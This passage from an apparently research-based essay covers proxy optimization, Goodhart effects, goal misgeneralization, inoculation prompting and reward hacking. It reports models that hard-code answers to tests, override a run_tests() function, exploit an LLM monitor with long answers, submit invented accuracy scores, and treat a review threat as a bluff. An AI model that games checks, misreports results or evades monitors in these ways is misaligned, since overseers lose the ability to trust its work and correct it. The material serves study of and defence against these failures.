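| Smallest weight edit | Yes | Yes, the size of the change, given the required output | Exactly |
| Weight set by hand | No | No | Does not apply |

The claim that every training procedure uses a computable signal is nearly right if it only means that procedures compute their changes from data. The one exception in the table is the hand-set weight, which few people would call training. Most methods also lower a quantity that someone could state in advance, though a common form of reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to. The claim that training ends near an optimum is much less reliable. It holds exactly for the weight edit, but we can infer little from that optimum about behaviour beyond a single input.

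According to the proxy view, heavy optimization exploits errors in a signal. This argument applies best when the signal scores the model's own behaviour and always rewards more of whatever scores highest. None of the three meanings quite captures these conditions. Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies meet them, whether the scores come from people, tests or an AI judge. DPO meets them partly, because its loss can keep rewarding larger differences between answers, but it learns from a fixed set of answers and can go wrong on ones nobody scored. Imitating unfiltered text and training on documents don't meet them, although both use proxies and can leave a model with the wrong goal.

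These two methods offer a partial escape because they avoid pushing the model toward the extreme of a flawed score. But they give developers no direct way to correct what the model does, and a model trained by imitation has little prospect of surpassing the people it copies. Developers of leading language models have generally not accepted these limits, so they begin with imitation and then add preference training or reinforcement learning. The finished model has therefore also been under the kind of pressure that the proxy view describes.

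## Whether limiting optimization keeps the proxy's errors small

A training procedure that scores a model's behaviour doesn't have to maximize the score. Developers can stop training early, penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, or pick at random among good answers instead of taking the best. If the proxy ranks ordinary behaviour mostly correctly, limited optimization could bring much of the benefit and little of the error, but it is hard to know how much optimization is too much.

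### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of increasing optimization pressure. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimized a language model against each proxy.

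They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more pressure. The divergence from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all answers by proxy score, assuming no ties, and let u be the share that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer from the starting model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, which give KL in nats, the KL from the starting model is 1.4 for best-of-10 sampling, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 10 for best-of-60,000.

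With d as the square root of KL, two simple curves fitted the gold reward R, measured from its starting value:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. At a quarter of the peak's divergence, the model has three quarters of the peak gain, and at four times the peak's divergence, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

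One riddle in their test set is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the chosen answer was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Single questions are noisy, though, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. With n at 30,000, the chosen answer was about potholes. The gold model scored it above the correct answer, a sponge, so the gold model is also only a proxy for a good answer.

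Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, each point gained on the proxy would add half a point of true reward on average, and the true reward would never decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Wang and colleagues agree and add that superficial traits dominate the score for such answers. Training the proxy on new comparisons can therefore postpone the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing a reinforcement learning run into k stages, each with a newly trained proxy, adds βd log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of stages.

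Later work found similar patterns in newer models. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √log m, where m is the number of comparisons, although log m fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Extra data therefore raise the peak slowly, since √log m rises by only about 40% when m goes from 600 to 300,000. The paper's experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model with 4 billion parameters rather than training one, and leading models are far larger.

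Aouad and colleagues also propose a way to set the limit beforehand. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pm)})

where K is the permitted divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. They conclude that K should be about log(pm). With 300,000 comparisons, that is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 5.7 nats if p is one in a thousand, and the paper gives no way to measure p for a real model. The theorem also concerns how much anyone can gain, not where harm begins. The proxy that the proof constructs never leads to a decline, however large K becomes. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward.

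### Why the path turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the decline with the geometry behind the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which treats policies as points and rewards as directions. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, because the frequencies of their actions can't be negative and must add up to a fixed total. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too, as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path meets a face, it has to turn and follow the face, which may lower the true reward.

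Suppose that the coding assistant divides its time between cases that the tests cover, cases that they hardly cover, and idling. Spending all its time on one of these would earn a proxy reward of 3, 1 or 0, respectively, and a true reward of 1, 2 or 0. The directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are then 71 degrees apart. The assistant starts by dividing its time equally.

| Stage | Covered cases | Uncovered cases | Idling | Proxy reward | True reward |
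|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Idling reaches zero | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Optimum of the proxy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the extra work on covered cases mostly uses idle time, which can be lost without harm. Once no idle time is left, all the time for further work on them comes from the uncovered cases.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such declines are in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the true reward declines in real training runs, but it shows that the decline can occur without a specially constructed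 example.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Let θ be the largest angle that the developers think possible between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction may be up to θ from the proxy's, on the side opposite the step, so the step could lower the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The developers stop before the first such step.

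In the example, the second stage runs at 49 degrees to the proxy's direction. Developers who allowed for any angle above 41 degrees would stop in time, with a true reward of 1.25. Developers who were sure the angle was at most 30 degrees would continue to the proxy's optimum and lose the whole gain. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

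In their experiments, where they could calculate the true angle, the rule prevented every decline. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the reward might fall under any reward function within the angle. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at 2.5 would have lost a sixth of the attainable 3. The rule also requires knowing how often each action is taken in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from sample runs, which they expect to be resource-intensive and noisy in large environments.

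### When a penalty for moving away fails

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty proportional to KL from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping early and didn't increase the gold reward available at a given divergence. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns.

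Suppose an answer from the starting model gets a proxy score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and the extreme scores are all due to error. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it gives an answer scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand instead of one time in a trillion. Such answers average 15,000, so the mean score rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats, because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability, and a billionfold change to one answer in a thousand adds little to that average. If the policy instead gives an answer scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the mean rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the first change would raise the mean by 10 points with a divergence of 10 nats, and aiming for higher scores would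 not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

Some policies can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward at almost no penalty while their true reward stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, although the resulting model is no worse than the starting one. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training that samples answers would almost never come across an answer with a probability of one in a trillion, just as the robot in the earlier example almost never pressed its button. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

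Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled answers mostly looked normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text in the larger model found nothing worth exploiting, since producing the best result 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by about 0.03. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

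Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that real errors aren't independent of the true reward, and they show how fragile the guarantee is. Let the true reward be normally distributed with variance 1. Let the error have variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and be zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for the best answers. Selecting for very high proxy scores then yields mediocre answers with large errors, because those are far more common than excellent answers. (The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. It is actually 1, but either way it stops growing.)

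Errors can't be heavy-tailed when the reward is a pass or a fail, since no error can exceed 1. But a KL penalty does little to prevent a shortcut that the model already takes often. Raising the coding assistant's rate of hard-coding from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, about as much as best-of-16 sampling produces.

### Capping how much likelier an action can become

The penalty failed in the heavy-tailed example because it allowed one rare kind of answer to become a billion times as likely. A quantilizer directly limits how many times as likely any answer can become. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to maximizing a flawed objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

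A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions, such as what the starting model or a person would do. It ranks the actions by the proxy and samples at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. For any kind of harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

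With q at 1%, expected harm rises at most a hundredfold. If one in 100,000 of the assistant's ordinary patches deletes a user's data, at most one in 1,000 will do so after quantilizing. This worst case occurs if every such patch ranks in the top 1%. The bound holds however the proxy errs and however heavy its tails are. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because its density nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. Best-of-100 sampling also raises expected harm at most a hundredfold. For n = 60,000, however, the guarantee is close to useless.

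The cap applies equally to good actions. If the base distribution solves a problem one time in a million, the quantilizer solves it at most one time in 10,000. An introductory post, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes choosing the percentage as a trade-off between effectiveness and risk, and notes that quantilizers are still theoretical.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if developers repeat the selection. An assistant that samples from the top 1% at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely as before, so the quantilizer has to rank complete plans instead of single steps. Repeated training has the same problem. In the earlier example of an assistant that imitates its own passing patches, 55% of patches passed in the first round, so no patch could become more than about 1.8 (1/0.55) times as likely. Each further round multiplied the limit again, which let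 hard-coded patches take over.

### Whether anyone can find the breaking point

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance when more optimization will start to do harm. According to the results they cite, that point depends on the tail of the difference between the score and the goal, which nobody can calculate because nobody can write the goal down. They consider harm under strong optimization a plausible default for general-purpose systems. They therefore propose that developers stop optimizing early, leaving a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

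The tail of the difference can't be the whole explanation. Replacing a score with its logarithm changes that tail but not the ranking of models, so strong optimization selects the same models as before. The important question is how good the highest-scoring models really are. Developers can investigate that without a formula by having experts examine a sample of a model's work. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements in much the same way.

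Measurements up to 6 nats were enough for Gao and colleagues to forecast the gold reward up to 10 nats, which also counts against the strongest reading of the claim. But they could calculate their gold reward whenever they needed it, and no developer can do the same for users' judgment of whether software works. They also caution that their curves may fail once models can manipulate the evaluator, and that failure would not show up in a forecast based on weaker optimization pressure or a weaker model.

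A fitted curve, a bound on the angle and a KL penalty are more exposed to this problem than a quantilizer, because they all depend on assumptions about how the proxy will err under stronger optimization than anyone has yet applied. A quantilizer depends on how much harm the base distribution does, which developers can observe beforehand, though only with limited precision. If 10,000 ordinary patches include no disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, and a hundredfold increase would bring it to 3%, which is far too high for a disaster that must never happen.

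Stopping short of the estimated peak makes sense even when the peak's location is uncertain. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at a quarter of the optimal divergence loses a quarter of the gain, while going to four times that divergence loses all of it. The evidence for restricting model capacity is weaker. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, though two sizes are limited evidence.

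It also matters whether developers can recover from optimizing too far. If the coding assistant's patches get worse, its developers can notice the decline and restore an earlier copy of the model, so they don't need to know beforehand how much optimization is too much. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that come to resist correction. With such a system, developers might discover that they had optimized too far only after they could no longer go back.

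## Experiments where the signal and the learned aims came apart

Early stopping, penalties and quantilizers limit the damage from errors in a signal. They don't help when a model learns the wrong aim from an error-free signal, as the agent in the mazes with red doors might. That example was hypothetical, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the same failure in trained agents. Later experiments on language models varied the training examples and the accompanying instructions separately, and the instructions mattered a great deal.

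### Agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of levels that all had the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

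In the training levels, running right always led to the coin, so even a correct reward could not separate the two aims.

An agent that runs to the right will get some coins by accident. To measure how often, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a crude program that only moved right, jumping at random. After 200 million training steps, the agent got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The program got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, so there is little sign that it was pursuing the coin.

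Armstrong and colleagues then tried to correct the aim without giving any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The original reward had left open which was intended, so a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's answer, got it 65.42% of the time. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produces its candidates.

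Langosco and colleagues found a simpler remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in testing. The reward function stayed the same, but in those levels an agent that only ran right could miss the coin and earn nothing, so running right no longer scored as well as seeking the coin. This fits Christiano's argument that inductive bias matters less once one policy steadily outscores another.

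The bias was harder to train away in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went there even when it was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. The agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large, even though doing so no longer always earned the reward.

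In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. Marklund and colleagues showed how a learned reward can value a means as if it were the end. These agents made a similar mistake even though their reward was correct.

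### Which features become goals

If a correct reward is consistent with several aims, developers need a way to predict which one a model will adopt. Langosco and colleagues tested a simple case by training an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then giving it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape.

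Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question systematically and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a different combination of three colours and four shapes, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its object and −0.1 for every other step. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight red or black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. To test the agents, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

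Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent preferred one object to the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest.

The agent's choices also depended on its whole history. Values learned for the first goal persisted after training on the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have.

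Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that tracks ten numbers per agent, one for each feature, while the networks themselves have 4.8 million parameters. Let φ list the features of the training goal and φ′ those of another object, and let V be the value that the agent gives to an object. If all values start at zero, then after training on one goal

V(φ′) = V(φ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

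where S is a fitted table of how readily the agents learn each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. This resembles the dot product of gradients in Turner's case. Training on one object carries over to another according to how similar the network treats them as being.

Suppose that shape counts four times as much as colour and that the agents never confuse features. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 80% of the red cross's value and a red ring has 20%. If the agent then trains on a blue cross, it only has to learn the missing 20%, most of which goes to the shape. Blue ends up with 4% of a full goal's value, compared with 20% if the agent had trained on the blue cross from the start. Red keeps its 20%, so the agent would choose a red ring over a blue ring, although its most recent training rewarded only a blue object.

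The fitted model uses 57 numbers for all agents, including 190 additional agents that Brown and Young trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, while a version that used only the last goal did worse. What an agent had trained on therefore mattered more than the order.

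These results support the rival view's claim that learned aims depend on more than the current reward. The reward also had an influence, since agents tended to pursue objects that resembled the ones they had trained on. One study found a preference for colour and the other for shape, which is a reason to be wary of general rules about inductive bias. Brown and Young attribute their result to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, which earlier research had found to favour shape. Their study used one network design, one algorithm and one training run per sequence of goals. It also built the objects from a short list of features, and nobody has such a list for the possible aims of a coding assistant.

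### Honest solutions that taught cheating

In 2025 a team mentored by Turner tried to make a language model cheat by training it only on honest solutions. The team used programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the expected answer for the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might be 20. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case.

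The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only those that another language model judged honest. They then checked the answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

They then deleted the instruction and trained the model on these examples as if it had been answering an ordinary request, a step they call recontextualization. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training. When the researchers trained it on honest answers and kept the instruction, the model cheated less.

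The recontextualized model cheated almost as much as a model trained entirely on cheating solutions. That comparison overstates the effect, because the second model was trained with the instruction to cheat left in. The second model could learn to cheat when told to, whereas the recontextualized model had no such instruction to account for its examples.

The most likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In the training examples, 50% of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function. In a random sample of ten passages, however, the researchers judged seven to be innocent, one borderline and two clearly suspicious.

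A model can also pass on traits through statistical patterns unrelated to the meaning of its text, but such patterns mostly affect models of the same kind. The team therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more after recontextualized training than after training with the instruction in place, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

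Turner took the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action, but the evidence is indirect. The model learned by imitation, so the loss applied to every word of the reasoning as well as to the program. It may have learned to write about passing tests and then acted on what it wrote. Training a model on the programs alone would have helped to separate these explanations. The team did not do this, but agreed that it would be a valuable test.

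For the same reason, the labels were perfect only for the final programs. The signal as a whole still favoured a model that thinks about special cases unprompted, so a defender of the proxy view could say that a proxy gap remained. Reinforcement learning has this problem too, because rewarding a correct program makes all the text that led to it more likely, including any reasoning about how to fool the tests. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains with the same instructions it had when it wrote its answers. The researchers think their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests.

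### Bad examples with an instruction that asks for them

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction that asks for that behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* with answers to mathematics problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits from such answers. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

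Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising each example is to the model. In the logit formula given earlier, the push toward a demonstrated word is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the word's current probability. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. The instruction then lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.01, which makes the push toward Spanish 99 times weaker but leaves the push toward capitals unchanged. In a further test, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

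The technique matters more for a phenomenon called emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of misconduct leads to many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which models trained on insecure code, written without warning the user, later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks.

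Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to such training data. This greatly reduced the broader misconduct when they later tested the models without the instruction. It also worked on examples of cheating and on examples of odd tastes in art and music, which were harmless but had still caused misalignment. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. Models trained with the malicious instruction still showed the narrow behaviour in their training data, such as writing insecure code, when tested without it.

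In other cases inoculation reduced the narrow behaviour too. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. They counted a program as correct if it passed that test and two hidden ones. Some training prompts included an instruction to write code that would pass only the visible test. Once the instruction was removed, the model wrote more correct programs and hard-coded less than when trained without it. With two of the four instructions tested, the model did better than before training. It could still learn from the hard-coded examples how to follow a request and write valid code.

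Wichers and colleagues found similar benefits for flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, but the results for the small Qwen model fit it less well, because none of the instructions made that model hard-code anything before training. The instructions may have made hard-coded answers more likely, but not likely enough to appear. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to draw out the unwanted behaviour in tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests.

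Inoculation has other weaknesses. Developers must know which behaviour to name, and small changes in wording can matter. For flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the benefit may shrink with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

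The strongest evidence from a realistic setting comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who tested inoculation in a production reinforcement-learning setup at Anthropic. The model could earn the reward by cheating, and the researchers told it in the instructions that this was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models.

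Cheating rose in the experiment by Turner's team even though every final program was honest. In the Qwen experiment, where every program was a cheat, cheating fell with the right instruction. Honest final programs were neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's later conduct simply reflects the errors in its training signal.

Defenders of the proxy view can reply that inoculation narrows the gap between the signal and the requested task. Wichers and colleagues describe their method as changing the instructions to fit the signal, instead of changing the signal to fit the task. If a user asks for code that passes one test, a hard-coded answer meets the request, so the signal no longer misranks it. But the gap remains for the task that developers care about. They don't need a better grader to get a better model, but they do need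 the model to treat the training request and later requests as different, which depends on how it generalizes.

### Misconduct that returns with a cue

The same dependence can hide misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being malicious and evil, then asked it unrelated questions under various other instructions. Some harmless instructions, such as one to be a truthful assistant, brought back misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

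Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case with 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, a model trained on these data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without any instruction, four of the ten never gave that name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. When given the training instruction again, the models that inoculation had worked on gave the name almost every time. Some also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character, or when told to be funny when role-playing. After training with a different instruction, only instructions that closely resembled it triggered the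 behavior, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

These were small experiments in imitation, mostly on text that another model had written. Production reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and includes its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the training instruction brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also eliminated the effect of harmless variants of the instruction. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% in the original experiment without reasoning to 3.1% after training on answers with full reasoning. Including the reasoning explains only part of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning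 from the same answers. Training on its own answers did not help a third model, Qwen3-32B.

Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When 20% of the data was insecure code, asking for the answer as Python text raised the rate to 22.3%. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have little reason to run that test.

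Later safety training can leave the same kind of gap. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat and trained them to behave well in conversation. Misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks with tools. Estimates of how well any such method works therefore depend heavily on which situations researchers think to test.

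### Closing a loophole in the reward

None of this means that developers can neglect the signal. In a more recent experiment, researchers put a loophole into reinforcement learning and compared several ways of dealing with it. They rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving difficult programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests.

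Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. If each training step used 256 answers, that is about one attempt every four steps. In every run without countermeasures, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models gave wrong solutions with fake tests 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they replaced the tests even though their solutions were correct. Unlike the reward button in the earlier example, this shortcut appeared often enough for training to reinforce it.

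Correcting the signal worked well. When the researchers used a perfect monitor to penalize every cheat, cheating stayed near zero. These models also solved more problems than models trained without a loophole, which surprised the researchers. Excluding the cheats from training was slightly less effective, with cheating at 0.9%. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests still earned full reward, and replacing the tests became more common during training even though no successful cheat contributed to an update. As with the honest programs from GPT-4o-mini, training on correct outcomes reinforced something the developers didn't want.

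Imperfect monitors gave less reliable protection. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs with a penalty learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate across the three was 15%. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time during training, but a penalty based on it kept cheating at zero. The kind of errors a monitor makes can therefore matter more than the number. When the researchers used a language model as the judge and excluded the answers it flagged, two of three runs learned to cheat. In one run the answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. Small differences between the methods mean little with only three runs each, but the models had apparently begun to exploit the monitor as well as the tests.

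The signal therefore strongly influenced what models did in the training tasks. Models normally cheated when it was left unfixed, and fixing it nearly eliminated the cheating. The experiments on inoculation and emergent misalignment mostly concern what a model carries from those tasks into other situations. They leave open whether a cheating model values the reward itself, since none of them made a model choose between getting reward and doing the task for its own sake.

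Inoculation was the least dependable countermeasure in the loophole experiment. Some runs rarely cheated once the researchers removed the instruction, while others had almost fully learned to cheat. The instruction that protected best also reduced the model's programming performance the most. These results are compatible with the large reduction at Anthropic because the two teams measured different things. The loophole researchers measured cheating on programming problems but not wider misconduct. By their account, MacDiarmid and colleagues measured wider misconduct but didn't test how much the model still cheated without the instruction.

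## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue the grader

The models that replaced their own tests in the loophole experiment may have learned only that trick for earning reward, or they may have learned a more general habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying it. Unlike the trick, the general habit doesn't require a test function to replace, so a model can apply it to any task that looks graded, even if the grader rewards something trivial or harmful.

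Turner's 2022 argument concerned a further step, in which a model comes to want reward for its own sake and would abandon the task to get it. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a way to measure the more general habit. They call it reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

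### Why cheating doesn't reveal a motive

Reinforcement learning is often associated with more specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning to the same pretrained network, did so 13.9% of the time. All of the two models' training after pretraining differed, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference.

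One of R1-Zero's tasks was to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, found that it never loads the trained model, and submitted invented scores and an empty file. Its written reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. This behavior could reflect a wish to finish the task as R1-Zero understood it, a habit of satisfying whatever script it finds, or a wish for the grader's approval. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes with an exploit, and suggests that models often present exploits as ordinary problem-solving.

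A model's motive is unclear even when it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this." Turner lists four possibilities: the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward in itself.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very small test in which the prompt contains a conflict. The instructions ask for one kind of number, odd or even, and a stray field hints that the other kind earns reward. The researchers compared two checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, one early and one late, from a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3.

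The late checkpoint followed hints selectively. During training, the model increasingly exploited fields called "score" or "grade", but the late checkpoint ignored the field when the researchers renamed it "cost" or "loss". It could decode a hint written in a programming language known for being unreadable. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that this would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

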